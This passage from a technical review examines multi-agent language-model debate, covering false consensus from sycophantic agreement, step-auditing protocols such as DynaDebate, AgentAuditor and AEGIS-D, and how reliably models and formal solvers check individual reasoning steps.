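Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, studied sycophancy in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B. They took questions on which agents disagreed and at least one was right, and counted how often the group failed to end in unanimous agreement on the right answer. On commonsense questions, pairs of identical agents failed 82 percent of the time with Qwen and 86 percent with Llama, while groups of three failed 43 and 49 percent of the time. Some of these groups still disagreed at the end, so the figures overstate false consensus. Groups of three may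 also have done better because they can start with a correct majority, which is impossible for a divided pair.

Yao and colleagues had GPT-5-mini rate how far each agent echoed its peers instead of reasoning independently. Across the settings they tested on commonsense questions, this rating had a 0.90 correlation with how often agents abandoned correct answers. This is consistent with agents giving in without a good reason, but doesn't prove it. Instructions to be more or less agreeable had only a modest effect. Two Qwen agents scored between 82.0 and 83.9 percent on commonsense questions across all combinations of eight levels of agreeableness, and scored lowest when both were at the most agreeable level. The largest difference between combinations in any setting was 5.9 points.

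A model's ability matters more in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, which uses logic puzzles about knights who always tell the truth, knaves who always lie and spies who may do either. The agents, usually three, debate one character at a time to work out who is who. When an agent began in a wrong majority, Gemini 2.5 Flash ended with the right answer 34.4 percent of the time, GPT-5 mini 30.0 percent, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as little as 3.6 percent. Every model stayed right more than 97 percent of the time when it began in a correct majority. Escapes from a wrong majority were rare, but they had the strongest positive association with a puzzle's final accuracy.

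These debates raised the share of fully solved puzzles from 17 to 69 percent with four characters and from 3 to 36 percent with eight. But these figures compare the final answers with the agents' first answers, not with what they could have achieved by revising alone, which can also help a great deal. On GSM-Hard, a single attempt by one Qwen2.5-7B agent was right 25.6 percent of the time, while ten copies that each revised twice without seeing the others' answers and then voted were right 61.0 percent of the time.

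An agent may change its answer without changing what it represents internally. *Silent Dissent* (2026) tests this with questions that depend on an intermediate fact, such as the country where the Sagrada Família stands. In three of the four models, agents that yielded to a majority still represented their original intermediate fact, as well as the fact behind their peers' answer. Strengthening the internal signal for the original fact made two Qwen models return to their first answer, but not a Gemma model. Even when a vote is unanimous, some agents may therefore still represent information that would support the right answer.

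### Larger groups and the starting majority

A larger group does not help if most of its members begin with the same mistake. *One Axis, No Brake* (Hu, 2026) tested groups of 6 to 24 agents that saw how many others had chosen each option, and sometimes their average confidence, but none of their reasoning. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the final consensus was right on 71 to 100 percent of questions when most agents started right, and on 0 to 32 percent when most started wrong. Groups of 24 did no better than groups of 6. A correct minority lost 71 to 100 percent of the time, though each run had only about 5 to 21 questions that could test this.

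Hu uses a simple model to estimate the tipping point. Let $p$ be the share of agents who are right, $\mu$ the share of the wrong agents who choose the most popular wrong answer, and $c$ the average confidence of wrong agents divided by that of right agents. The right answer has more weight behind it when $p>\mu c(1-p)$, so the tipping point is

$$p^*=\frac{\mu c}{1+\mu c}$$

With the measured averages of $\mu=0.61$ and $c=0.95$, the predicted tipping point is about 37 percent. A correct minority of 40 percent could therefore win, because the wrong agents are divided among several answers. In the shop problem, everyone who makes the mistake gets 34, so $\mu$ is 1 and the right answer needs about half of the agents. The prediction roughly matched the tipping point in the experiments, but showing or hiding confidence did not change the results, so Hu treats the model as an illustration.

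Hu also explains why it is hard to block only the harmful changes. A change is harmful exactly when the agent's first answer was right, so a filter for harmful changes would have to recognize right answers. Hu tested several signals of correctness, including stated confidence and the models' internal activity. Given one right and one wrong answer, the best signals ranked the right one higher between 64 and 89 percent of the time, depending on the model and test. In Hu's simulation, a filter needed to do this about 96 percent of the time to prevent most wrong consensus on the hardest questions. An external test of the answer would avoid this limit because it adds information that the agents don't have.

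### Reading the steps without having to check them

Hu's agents saw only answers, but agents in most of these debates also saw some of one another's reasoning. Wynn and colleagues asked their agents to examine their own solutions and those of others. Bertalanič and Fortuna told theirs to evaluate their peers' reasoning carefully because "they may be wrong." An agent could meet either request by writing a new explanation and adopting the majority's answer, without naming the step that led it to switch. The explanation did not affect the final vote.

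These experiments are therefore evidence against relying on agents to check steps voluntarily, but they do not show that a protocol requiring such checks would fail. In the shop problem, such a protocol would not let B settle the tax dispute by pointing out that C agrees.

The logic puzzles are closer to judging individual reasoning steps, because agents debate each character's role before moving to the next. An external model, DeepSeek-R1, rated the soundness of their arguments. Agents who followed highly rated arguments ended with the right role more than 90 percent of the time, while those who did not were usually right less than 55 percent of the time. Good arguments may be more common on easy puzzles, which could explain some of this gap. The experiment also did not compare this format with a debate about whole solutions, so it can't show how much the smaller steps helped.

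### How far the results carry to stronger models

Most of the evidence comes from models that are small, old or both. Bertalanič and Fortuna also ran a few preliminary tests on other models, with 100 questions per test, and found premature agreement in a larger one. Qwen2.5-32B, which has more than four times as many parameters as their main Qwen model, reached 96.5 percent agreement in debate on GSM-Hard, but its accuracy was 58.6 percent, compared with 63.0 percent when it revised its answers alone.

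Results were more mixed for Qwen3-8B in its thinking mode, which reasons at length before answering. It changed no more than about 6 percent of its answers in any round. On MMLU-Hard, debate raised its accuracy from 86 to 90 percent, while revising alone raised it to 87 percent. On GSM-Hard, it scored 72.0 percent after debate and 73.6 percent after revising alone. Debate also produced one large gain among mixed teams of small models. Llama and Ministral scored 62 percent on GSM-Hard after debate, compared with 50 percent after revising alone, but they did worse in debate than alone on MMLU-Hard.

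In the logic puzzles, stronger models overcame wrong majorities much more often, but they still failed to do so about two thirds of the time. Hu found that models stopped getting better at recognizing their own right answers well before the largest size tested, 72 billion parameters.

None of these experiments used the strongest models available in late 2026, so the exact rates should not be applied to those models. Copies of a more accurate model will start with a correct majority more often, which should make false consensus rarer on questions that are easy for that model. It is still unknown what happens when most copies of a strong model make the same mistake. An experiment on current models would need questions hard enough to produce many such cases, and a control group in which each copy revises its answer without debating.

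## Experiments with protocols that audit reasoning steps

In the debates described so far, agents could read one another's reasoning but did not have to check it before adopting an answer. Three systems from 2026 make checking part of the procedure. In DynaDebate, the agents audit one another's solutions. In AgentAuditor, a separate model judges the points where the solutions differ. In AEGIS-D, five agents test a proposed answer, and the system accepts it only if at least three of them find positive evidence that it is right. All three systems outperformed simpler methods in their developers' tests. Only the AgentAuditor and AEGIS-D tests include figures on how often several agents endorsed a wrong answer.

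### Agents that audit one another

DynaDebate is the cooperative protocol that Li and colleagues proposed in January 2026. It begins before anyone solves the problem, when a model proposes several solution methods. Each method has to be sound for the problem at hand, and the methods have to be independent of one another. If there are $K$ methods, agent $i$ gets method number

$$((i-1) \bmod K)+1$$

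Three agents given three methods each use a different one, but if there are only two methods, the first and third agents share one, and comparing their work should reveal a careless mistake by either.

Each agent then writes its solution as a list of small steps. In the next round, the agents audit one another's steps and the transitions between them. Their instructions are to ignore how complete or fluent a solution looks and identify where it goes wrong. The main tests use three agents and two rounds, one to solve the problem and one to audit.

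If the agents are deadlocked, a verification agent runs a Python program or a web search and adds the result to the debate. The agents can disregard this result, and no rule disqualifies a solution when someone finds a bad step in it.

The verification agent also depends on disagreement. If all three agents say that the shop's customer pays 34 dollars, there is no deadlock to trigger verification, even though one line of Python would give 33.

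### What the step audit adds

Li and colleagues removed one part of DynaDebate at a time and measured accuracy with Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. The benchmarks included AIME, a hard high-school mathematics contest with 30 problems a year, and MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. They also used 300 questions each from GSM8K (grade-school math) and MMLU (general knowledge).

| Version | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 | GSM8K | MMLU |
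|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full DynaDebate | 33.3% | 36.7% | 83.8% | 95.7% | 83.0% |
| Without assigned methods | 30.0% | 16.7% | 81.4% | 95.0% | 80.7% |
| Without the step audit | 33.3% | 30.0% | 79.4% | 94.0% | 83.0% |
| Without the verification agent | 33.3% | 23.3% | 81.8% | 95.7% | 80.0% |

Without the step audit, the system solved 22 fewer problems on MATH500, five fewer on GSM8K and two fewer on AIME 2025, 29 in all. Removing the assigned methods reduced the number of correct answers by 28, and removing the verification agent reduced it by 23. The three parts contribute about equally overall, but on different questions. The step audit made no difference on MMLU, where many questions depend on a single fact and a web search is more useful than rechecking the reasoning.

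The AIME results are too noisy to be much evidence about the audit. The full system solved eight, 11 and seven of the 2025 problems with two, three and four agents, and seven, 11 and eight after one, two and three rounds. A loss of two problems is well within that range, and the 36.7 percent comes from the best setting Li and colleagues tried. The drop on MATH500 is better evidence, though not conclusive. It is about 1.8 standard errors if the two scores are treated as independent samples.

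A comparison with the standard debate method of Du and colleagues also suggests that the audit matters. On MATH500, the agents' first answers were about equally accurate, at 81.4 percent for DynaDebate and 81.6 percent for standard debate. After one exchange, DynaDebate rose to 83.8 percent and standard debate fell to 79.0 percent. Assigning different solution methods evidently did not improve the first answers, so the difference arose when the agents read one another's work. Without the step audit, DynaDebate scored 79.4 percent, almost the same as standard debate. The audit may still need DynaDebate's other two parts, because varied solution methods give it more to compare and the verification agent can check whether a calculation is correct.

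The gain over a plain vote, which samples several solutions and takes the most common answer, was smaller. The vote scored 81.6 percent on MATH500, 2.2 points below the full system and 2.2 points above the version without the audit. With GPT-4o-mini, DynaDebate beat the vote by less than a point on MATH500, but it solved four of the AIME 2025 problems while standard debate solved six.

Two rounds of DynaDebate took 18,121 tokens per problem, compared with 13,406 for standard debate. A first-round solution in standard debate took about 1,000 tokens, so DynaDebate's total would be enough for a vote among roughly 18 independent solutions. Extending debate to four rounds took 42,433 tokens and did not help, with a score of 82.8 percent.

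All these figures measure accuracy, not false consensus. The full system got 81 of the 500 MATH500 problems wrong, but the accuracy figure does not show how many of those wrong answers were unanimous. Li and colleagues found that the agents' solutions shared fewer words and steps than solutions from other methods did. That should make shared mistakes rarer, but two agents can still make the same mistake in different words.

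### Ruling on the point where solutions part

AgentAuditor, which Yang and colleagues introduced in February 2026, uses an auditor model to check the reasoning instead of the agents who wrote the solutions. It replaces only the final vote, so a developer can add it to an existing debate protocol. A program builds a tree of shared steps and branches. It divides each solution into short steps and adds the solutions one at a time. If the next step is similar enough to one already in the tree at that point, the two share a node. Otherwise, the new step starts a branch. At each split, the auditor model picks the branch with the sounder facts, logic and assumptions, and follows it to the next split until it reaches a final answer.

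The auditor reads only a few steps from each branch, called the evidence window, which keeps the task small. The window can miss the mistake, because solutions do not always diverge at the step where one of them goes wrong. In the shop problem, A first says that the discount is 10 dollars, while B and C first say that the price falls by 25 percent. The tree splits there, although both statements are true. If the window is two steps long, the auditor also reads the true statement that tax adds 10 percent. The mistake, an invalid "so", comes in the third step. A longer window would include it but give the auditor more to read.

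The program could also merge steps that contradict each other, because it compares numerical representations of the steps, and those for "the tax is 3 dollars" and "the tax is 4 dollars" are very similar. The tree would then not split at the actual dispute. Yang and colleagues chose the similarity threshold by trying a range of values on validation data.

One wrong ruling can also eliminate the right solution early. Three solutions can split at most twice, so an auditor that is right 90 percent of the time at each split would choose the right branch both times in about 81 percent of cases. An optional beam search reduces this risk by keeping more than one branch. If the branches end in the same answer, the system returns it. If they differ, the auditor compares them again, or solves the problem itself and looks for a branch that matches. If neither works, the system returns the majority's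 answer. Accuracy fell when Yang and colleagues turned the beam search off.

### Training the auditor to ignore popularity

The auditor's prompt includes the number of agents supporting each branch and an instruction to judge the reasoning, not its popularity. Language models tend to favor the majority anyway, so Yang and colleagues trained the auditor on questions with known answers where some agents were right and others wrong. For each split, the training data pairs a branch that led to the right answer with one that led to a wrong answer. The majority is right in some pairs and wrong in others. If the data contained only wrong majorities, the auditor could learn to pick whichever branch had less support.

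The training method is direct preference optimization, which minimizes

$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here $x$ is what the auditor reads at a split, $y_w$ is the choice of the right branch and $y_l$ is the choice of the wrong one. The auditor in training assigns probabilities $\pi$, and the original model assigns $\pi_0$. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how far the auditor may drift from the original model. The loss falls as the auditor becomes more likely than the original model to choose the right branch and less likely to choose the wrong one.

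These labels come from final answers, so a branch that reaches the right answer by luck counts as the better reasoning in the training data. Lightman and colleagues had found the same weakness in outcome supervision.

### How often the auditor recovers a correct minority

For GSM8K and AMC, a set of problems from the American Mathematics Competitions, Yang and colleagues separated the questions the majority got right from those the majority got wrong but at least one agent got right. The table shows how often each method returned the right answer.

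| Final decision by | GSM8K, majority right | GSM8K, correct minority | AMC, majority right | AMC, correct minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| A judge that reads every solution | 89.6% | 6.7% (doubtful) | 83.3% | 72.7% |
| A model that solves the problem again | 76.9% | 34.7% | 75.0% | 3.6% (doubtful) |
| AgentAuditor | 97.3% | 65.4% | 91.7% | 81.8% |

On GSM8K, AgentAuditor chose the correct answer in about two thirds of the cases where only a minority of agents had it, and overturned 2.7 percent of correct majorities. At those rates, it is more accurate than a majority vote if there is more than one correct minority for every 24 correct majorities. On AMC, where it overturned 8.3 percent of correct majorities, the threshold is about one for every ten.

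The judge's 6.7 percent recovery rate on GSM8K is inconsistent with the paper's main results. When the solutions came from debate, the majority was right on 83.5 percent of GSM8K questions. A judge that overturned a tenth of those majorities and recovered only 6.7 percent of correct minority answers could score at most about 76 percent, but its score in the main results is 83.2 percent. The true recovery rate is probably much higher. An earlier version of the paper put the judge's recovery rate about nine points behind AgentAuditor's. That matches the gap on AMC, and it would mean a rate of about 56 percent on GSM8K. If so, AgentAuditor's clearest advantage over the judge is that it overturns fewer correct majorities.

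The AMC percentages match whole numbers out of 11 and 12, which suggests that each group had only about a dozen questions. If so, AgentAuditor beat the judge by one question in each group. The 3.6 percent for solving the problem again probably has a misplaced decimal point, since four out of 11 is 36.4 percent.

Overall accuracy is a more reliable basis for comparison. Across four ways of organizing the agents and four tests, AgentAuditor beat the majority vote by an average of 3.2 percentage points. After a debate, it raised accuracy from 83.5 to 87.4 percent on GSM8K and from 19.3 to 24.7 percent on AMC. The gain was smaller with better agents. On GSM8K, it was 3.7 points for a three-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.4 points for Qwen2.5-7B, for which the majority vote was already right 93.6 percent of the time. None of the models had more than eight billion parameters.

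AgentAuditor used 973 tokens per question to reach its decision, compared with 1,762 for the judge that read every solution and 2,046 for the model that solved the problem again. It used fewer tokens than the judge only because it read less; it wrote somewhat more. These figures exclude the debate itself, which uses the same number of tokens whichever method decides the outcome.

A separate experiment on factual questions helps show whether the tree or the training produced the gains. MuSiQue questions require linking several facts from supplied texts, and TriviaQA questions cover general knowledge.

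| Final decision by | MuSiQue | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 29.8% | 59.9% |
| A judge that reads every solution | 30.5% | 58.5% |
| AgentAuditor without training | 32.3% | 60.9% |
| AgentAuditor with training | 34.2% | 63.4% |

Without training, AgentAuditor achieved more than half of its total gain on MuSiQue but less than a third on TriviaQA. Directing a model to the disputed steps therefore helps even without training. It is less clear how much the tree adds to a trained auditor, because the comparison does not include a judge that reads whole solutions and was trained on the same data.

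On TriviaQA, the judge that read everything recovered 53.0 percent of the cases in which the vote was wrong but some agent was right, while the trained auditor recovered 47.7 percent. The judge still scored lower overall because it overturned many more correct majorities, so a high recovery rate alone does not make a method better than a vote.

The auditor's rulings also depended partly on an irrelevant factor, the order in which it read the branches. When Yang and colleagues shuffled that order, the auditor changed 11.9 percent of its decisions on MuSiQue and 6.1 percent on TriviaQA. Accuracy moved by less than one point because the changes for better and worse nearly canceled out.

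### When no agent has the right answer

AgentAuditor can only choose among the answers that the agents gave. In the cases where the vote was wrong, no agent had the right answer 83.1 percent of the time on MuSiQue and 76.2 percent of the time on TriviaQA. Even a perfect auditor would have raised accuracy only to about 42 percent on MuSiQue and 69 percent on TriviaQA. Any further improvement has to come from better solutions by the agents, which DynaDebate tries to produce by assigning them different methods.

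The three agents agreed on 40.1 percent of the MuSiQue questions, but only 37.6 percent of those shared answers matched an accepted answer. About a quarter of all questions therefore ended in a unanimous wrong answer, and AgentAuditor left all of these unchanged because its tree contained no competing answer. Revision removes most disagreement, so the auditor should help more when applied to the agents' first solutions, but Yang and colleagues used three rounds of interaction in the math experiments.

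A protocol that also audits unanimous answers can do harm. *Debate, Not Voting* (2026) describes a system in which several models read the structure of a molecule from an image and two agents then discuss the result. The agent that proposes corrections is not allowed to overturn a structure on which all the image-reading models agree. In development, such changes made the results worse and never corrected a wrong answer. The system checks unanimous readings without debate, by redrawing the molecule and comparing the drawing with the original image.

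Whether to audit a unanimous answer depends on how often unanimous answers are right. Suppose a checker objects to 10 percent of right answers and 50 percent of wrong ones. If 95 percent of unanimous answers are right, it raises nearly four false objections for every justified one. If only 37.6 percent are right, as on MuSiQue, justified objections outnumber false ones by about eight to one. A justified objection does not supply the right answer, so the system then has to solve the problem again or report that it has no answer.

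### Accepting an answer only on positive evidence

*When Wrong Answers Look Right*, which Sun, Xu and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, describes AEGIS-D, a system that filters answers to competition problems before developers use them in training data or benchmarks. Because AEGIS-D can reject every answer, it doesn't need a dissenting agent to avoid a unanimous mistake. Rejecting an answer only makes the collection smaller, while including a wrong one can do lasting damage.

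Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VeRA*, give a fuller account of what appears to be the same experiment, with the same main figures. Five copies of GPT-5.2, set to a low level of reasoning effort, examine a candidate answer. Each has a different task:

- checking the algebra and formal consistency
- checking whether the theorems used apply
- solving the problem independently
- testing boundary cases and claims that a value is the best possible
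- checking the result with numerical or symbolic calculations

Each agent lists ways the answer could be wrong, carries out its own check and considers the strongest argument against its view. It then records one of three verdicts: evidence supports the answer, evidence refutes it, or the reasoning is insufficient but not refuted. The debate lasts up to five rounds, and in each round an agent must respond to an opposing claim and carry out a new concrete check. A unanimous vote can end the debate only after two full rounds.

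The acceptance rule, which Sun and colleagues call assessment gating, requires at least three agents to find support for the answer. By contrast, in the physics debates that Barnes and colleagues ran, an argument counted as correct if the opponent could not fault it. Under assessment gating, if five agents find neither a fault nor support, they reject the answer. This protects against mistakes that nobody can locate, but the system judges whether a final answer is right and does not certify every line of a proof.

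The test set contained 195 candidate answers to 58 hard problems. Each problem had one right candidate and two or three wrong ones, for a total of 58 right and 137 wrong. Cheng and colleagues compared the debate with a single call to the same model. These are averages over three runs:

| | Single judge | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted, of 137 | 24.7 | 3.0 |
| Right answers rejected, of 58 | 27.7 | 21.0 |
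| Precision (share of accepted answers that are right) | 55.1% | 92.5% |
| Recall (share of right answers that are accepted) | 52.3% | 63.8% |
| Problems with every candidate classified correctly, of 58 | 19.3 | 34.7 |

A wrong answer can pass only if at least three of the five agents find it supported, so each false acceptance is a case of false consensus. This happened for about 2 percent of the wrong answers. Because the comparison is with a single judge, it does not show how often five agents would have agreed on a wrong answer without the acceptance rule.

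The 92.5 percent precision also depends on the share of candidate answers that are right, which was about 30 percent in this test. If only 10 percent were right and the error rates stayed the same, precision would fall to about 76 percent, because there would be more wrong answers for each right one.

### Repeated checks and lost answers

The debate uses up to 25 model calls for each candidate, while the single judge uses one, so some of the improvement could come from repetition. If five single judges made independent mistakes and three had to approve an answer, they would accept about six of the 137 wrong answers and 54 percent of the right ones. Copies of one model share many mistakes, so a real vote would probably do worse. Even so, the calculation suggests that repetition alone could account for much of the drop in accepted wrong answers from 24.7 to 3.0.

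Sun and colleagues examined this with a 2×2 ablation, which varies two features in all four combinations. After accounting for repeated verification, they attribute most of the remaining reduction in false acceptances to assessment gating and the agents' different roles. The roles make the agents look for different kinds of error, and the gate stops an answer from passing merely because no agent refuted it.

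The strict rule also led the debate to reject 36 percent of the right answers, though the single judge rejected more. The single judge was a weak baseline, because it classified only 73 percent of the candidates correctly, and rejecting every candidate would have scored 70 percent. A stronger judge, or the same judge with 25 calls, would be a harder test.

A stricter rule can reduce coverage much more than this. In another part of their work, Cheng and colleagues tested whether a judge could tell a program's answer from altered versions of it. On 50 calibration items, requiring the judge to be right in four of five trials led to one false acceptance and three false rejections. Requiring all five removed the false acceptance but raised false rejections to 14.

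Some of the correct answers that the debate rejected had solutions that were especially hard to check, some met with mistaken mathematical objections, and others had mixed evidence that fell short of the threshold. A developer who filters data this way is therefore likely to lose some of the hardest problems, which may be the most valuable for training or testing a strong model. A cooperative debate that has to return an answer would also need a fallback for when the gate rejects the majority's answer. Returning that answer anyway would bring back the false consensus that the gate had stopped.

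## How reliably models check single steps, and when checking them fails to help

DynaDebate, AgentAuditor and AEGIS-D all did well in tests run by their own developers. However, *MAS-ProVe* (Venkataramani, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested checking across six multi-model systems and found no consistent gain. One possible reason is that the checkers are often wrong. Other researchers have measured how often by comparing models' verdicts on single steps with those of human experts.

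### Six systems with a checker added

One of the six systems is the cooperative debate of Du and colleagues. The other five arrange their model calls in different ways, and three of the six can change the arrangement from question to question. Every agent runs on GPT-5-mini. Each system generates three continuations where it would normally generate one, and a checker chooses which to keep. The checker does this either after each agent's response or after each iteration of the whole system, such as a round of debate.

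Venkataramani and colleagues compared three kinds of checker. A judge, again GPT-5-mini, reads the candidates and ranks them. A reward model gives each candidate a score for overall quality. A process reward model, trained on math solutions, scores unfinished work by how likely it is to lead to a right answer. The tests were the 2024 and 2025 AIME contests and GAIA, a set of questions that call for web searches. Six systems, three tests and two places to check make 36 comparisons for each checker:

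| Checker | Comparisons in which checking raised accuracy | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini as judge | 29 of 36 | +4.1 points |
| Reward model | 22 of 36 | +1.4 points |
| Process reward model | 16 of 36 | −1.5 points |

The judge's results are better than "no consistent gain" implies, but individual results are very noisy. Each math test has at most 30 problems, and the standard deviation across three runs reached 15 points. The unchecked systems also generated only one continuation at a time, so a simple vote among three unchecked runs might have produced part of the judge's gain.

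Debate benefited least from checking, which raised its accuracy in only four of 18 comparisons. The process reward model lowered debate's accuracy in all six comparisons where it did the checking. On AIME 2024, debate's accuracy rose from 74.1 to 81.1 percent when the judge checked each response but fell to 72.7 percent when the judge checked each round. On AIME 2025, it rose from 61.9 to 63.0 percent with checks on each response but fell to 53.3 percent with checks on each round. Venkataramani and colleagues write that debate is better suited to checks on whole rounds, but when the judge did the checking, debate was more accurate on both math tests with checks on single responses.

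A judge could help without being a strong solver. When a judge checked each response, average accuracy over all systems and tests rose from 47.0 percent to 49.9 with GPT-4o-mini, 51.8 with GPT-5-mini, and 52.6 with FARE-20B, an open model fine-tuned for evaluation.

When the judge, GPT-5-mini, saw only the current candidates, the average was 53.8 percent, two points higher than when it saw the full history. Summaries of the history cut the reading further. In a system called MaAS, summaries reduced it from about 8,800 tokens per question to 650, and accuracy on both math tests went up. On GAIA, though, five of the six systems did worse with summaries than with the full history, perhaps because the summaries dropped details from the searches. A fourth option, a summary of the history followed by the full current candidates, gave mixed results.

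Most of the improvement came from questions that a system already got right some of the time. With checking, it got more of these right in all three runs, but it rarely got a question right that it had previously failed every time. In their conference slides, Venkataramani and colleagues conclude that checking improves stability more than capability. Like AgentAuditor, the checker can only choose among the candidates it gets.

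These results are evidence against the idea that adding a checker to any multi-model system will make it more accurate. They are weaker evidence about step audits, because MAS-ProVe's checks are much coarser. An agent's response can be an entire solution, so the judge could choose among three responses without identifying a wrong inference. In DynaDebate, agents get specific objections to their steps, and AgentAuditor compares solutions at the points where they diverge. MAS-ProVe tested neither procedure, and it measured accuracy, not how often the agents agreed on a wrong answer.

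### How often a checker is right about a step

Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, measured directly how well models check steps. They collected 200 solutions to 80 recent olympiad-level problems, written by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Human experts, most with graduate training in mathematics, spent more than 500 hours labeling the 1,860 steps. They marked a step wrong if it contained an error, lacked adequate support or relied on an earlier wrong step. By this standard, 780 steps were wrong, and only 42 of the 200 solutions had no wrong step.

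| Checker | Right steps accepted | Wrong steps caught |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4% | 78.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 94.8% | 67.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5% | 43.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.0% | 37.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 87.1% | 28.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.4% | 10.1% |

Weak checkers fail mainly by accepting almost everything. MAS-ProVe used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B as its process reward model and GPT-5-mini as its judge. Here, the reward model caught 28 percent of the wrong steps and the judge caught 67 percent, which may help explain why the judge did better in MAS-ProVe. Qwen3-8B, which audited its peers in the DynaDebate experiments, missed more than 60 percent of the wrong steps here, though these problems were harder than DynaDebate's.

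A typical missed error was a claim with too little support. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro proved an equality at a single point and then used it as if it held everywhere. The open model Seed-OSS-36B accepted the step without mentioning the gap.

Even a checker that notices an error may object to the wrong step. GPT-5 objected to at least one step in 148 of the 158 flawed solutions, but its first objection fell on the true first error in only 107. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) describes one cause, which is that a bad step can look plausible until its consequences appear. In the shop problem, a checker might object to B's total of 34 dollars and not to the "so" that combined the percentages. If B then rechecks only the total, B will get the same number and the mistake will remain.

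GPT-5's false alarms led it to reject fewer sound solutions than its per-step rate implies. It objected to 5.6 percent of correct steps. If those errors were independent, it would reject about 40 percent of sound nine-step solutions, by the earlier calculation. It rejected six of the 42 sound solutions, or 14 percent. Its false alarms must either cluster in the same solutions or fall mostly in solutions that contain a real error elsewhere.

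Pandit and colleagues also compared checking with solving. Each of the three models that wrote the solutions usually labeled a larger share of its own steps correctly than it had written correctly. They take this as a sign that checking is easier. But a model that accepted every step would score the same on checking as on solving, so a model only has to catch a few errors to score higher on checking.

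More reasoning effort raised gpt-oss-120B's combined score for accepting right steps and catching wrong ones from 61 to 75 out of 100. Taking a vote among up to 16 quick checks barely changed the score of the smaller gpt-oss-20B. The models in these tests all date from 2025 or earlier, and later ones probably catch more errors. But the errors they have to catch may also be harder to spot, since all three models that checked one another's work found the weakest solver's errors easiest to spot.

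### Restating a step before checking it

A step in an ordinary solution often relies on something the writer said much earlier or never said. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) have a model rewrite a proof as short modules before anyone checks it. Each module contains its premises, its conclusion and the argument from one to the other, in ordinary language. A checker sees one module at a time, with any premises it inherits and the conclusions of other modules it cites. The checker assumes those conclusions are correct and decides whether the module's argument works. If every module passes and none of them depend on one another in a circle, the whole proof is sound.

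For the shop problem, B's disputed module might read:

- Premises: the discount is 25 percent of 40 dollars, and the tax is 10 percent of the discounted price.
- Conclusion: the total change is minus 15 percent of 40 dollars.

The mistake is much easier to see in this form than in B's original line, because the module names the two different amounts.

A real example from Barkallah and colleagues has the same structure. An AI-written olympiad proof first shows that a set cannot contain both a number and its negative. A later lemma treats this as meaning that all the nonzero numbers in the set have the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first statement but not the second. Given both statements, the checker caught the invalid inference.

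A final model call, the calibrator, discards trivial complaints and assigns the rest to steps of the original proof. The whole procedure runs several times, and one objection is enough to reject a step. Extra runs therefore catch more errors but also produce more false alarms.

On Hard2Verify, GPT-5.4 mini found about 90 percent of the wrong steps after eight runs, whether it checked the original text or the restated modules. Checking the restated modules produced 28 percent fewer false alarms per proof. Checking each original step separately did worse than the full method of restating the proof and checking its modules, whether or not the model could see the rest of the solution. Restating also helped on its own, since a single check of the whole restated proof beat a single check of the original.

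Research mathematics was harder. Barkallah and colleagues collected 100 papers whose authors had later corrected a total of 109 errors. After eight runs, both methods still missed roughly 40 percent of these errors. Restating found more of the errors than the other method did, and raised fewer objections that matched no known error. Some of those objections may have been right, because authors don't report every mistake.

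They also used 16 AI-written proofs on which expert referees agreed. GPT-5.5 had to identify what was wrong as well as where. In one run, it found 66 percent of the 24 errors the referees had identified with restating and 54 percent without, a difference of about three errors. About three quarters of its objections were correct either way.

Rewriting can introduce its own mistakes. A translator that shares B's confusion could write "the tax is 10 percent of 40 dollars" as a premise, which would make the module valid. Someone would have to compare the premise with the original question to find the fault. Barkallah and colleagues have a model look for differences between the two versions and repair them, but it can miss some. A translator might also fix a gap without saying so. The repaired proof would still support its conclusion, but the original author wouldn't deserve credit for a sound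 argument.

### Formal solvers as checkers

A formal solver, rather than a model, can check whether a conclusion follows. In *LogicTrack*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026) have a model state the context, background assumptions and new conclusion of each step as it reasons. GPT-4o-mini translates these into formulas. Z3, a formal solver, then tests whether the context and assumptions can all be true while the conclusion is false. If they cannot, the conclusion follows.

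Each step gets the score

$$\lambda F+(1-\lambda)V$$

where $F$ is 1 if the assumptions are acceptable and consistent with one another, and 0 otherwise. $V$ is 1 if Z3 proves the conclusion, 0 if Z3 refutes it or the translation is malformed, and a value in between if Z3 can't decide. The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. A step that scores below 0.8 goes back to the model with a description of what failed. If the new attempts fail too, the system keeps the best one and moves on.

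This reduced the share of steps that failed the solver's check for each of the seven models tested on eight reasoning benchmarks. For GPT-4o-mini, that share fell from 37 to 19 percent, and accuracy rose from 70.7 to 78.5 percent. The other six models gained between 0.2 and 4.3 percentage points in accuracy.

The drop in failed steps is weak evidence of better reasoning, because LogicTrack uses the same check to choose the steps and to grade them. A step can also fail the check without being wrong. On ProntoQA, which consists of simple chains of rules, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite answered 99 percent of questions correctly without LogicTrack, yet 64 percent of its steps failed. Some of these steps may be bad reasoning that happened to reach the right answer, but many probably failed because of poor translations or unstated assumptions.

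The formal logic also contributed only part of the gain in accuracy. On a set of tax-law questions, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 60.3 to 71.0 percent when LogicTrack scored only the assumptions, and to 73.2 percent when it also scored whether the conclusion followed. The solver, which checks whether the conclusion follows, had a much larger effect on the share of failed steps, reducing it from 37 to 11 percent.

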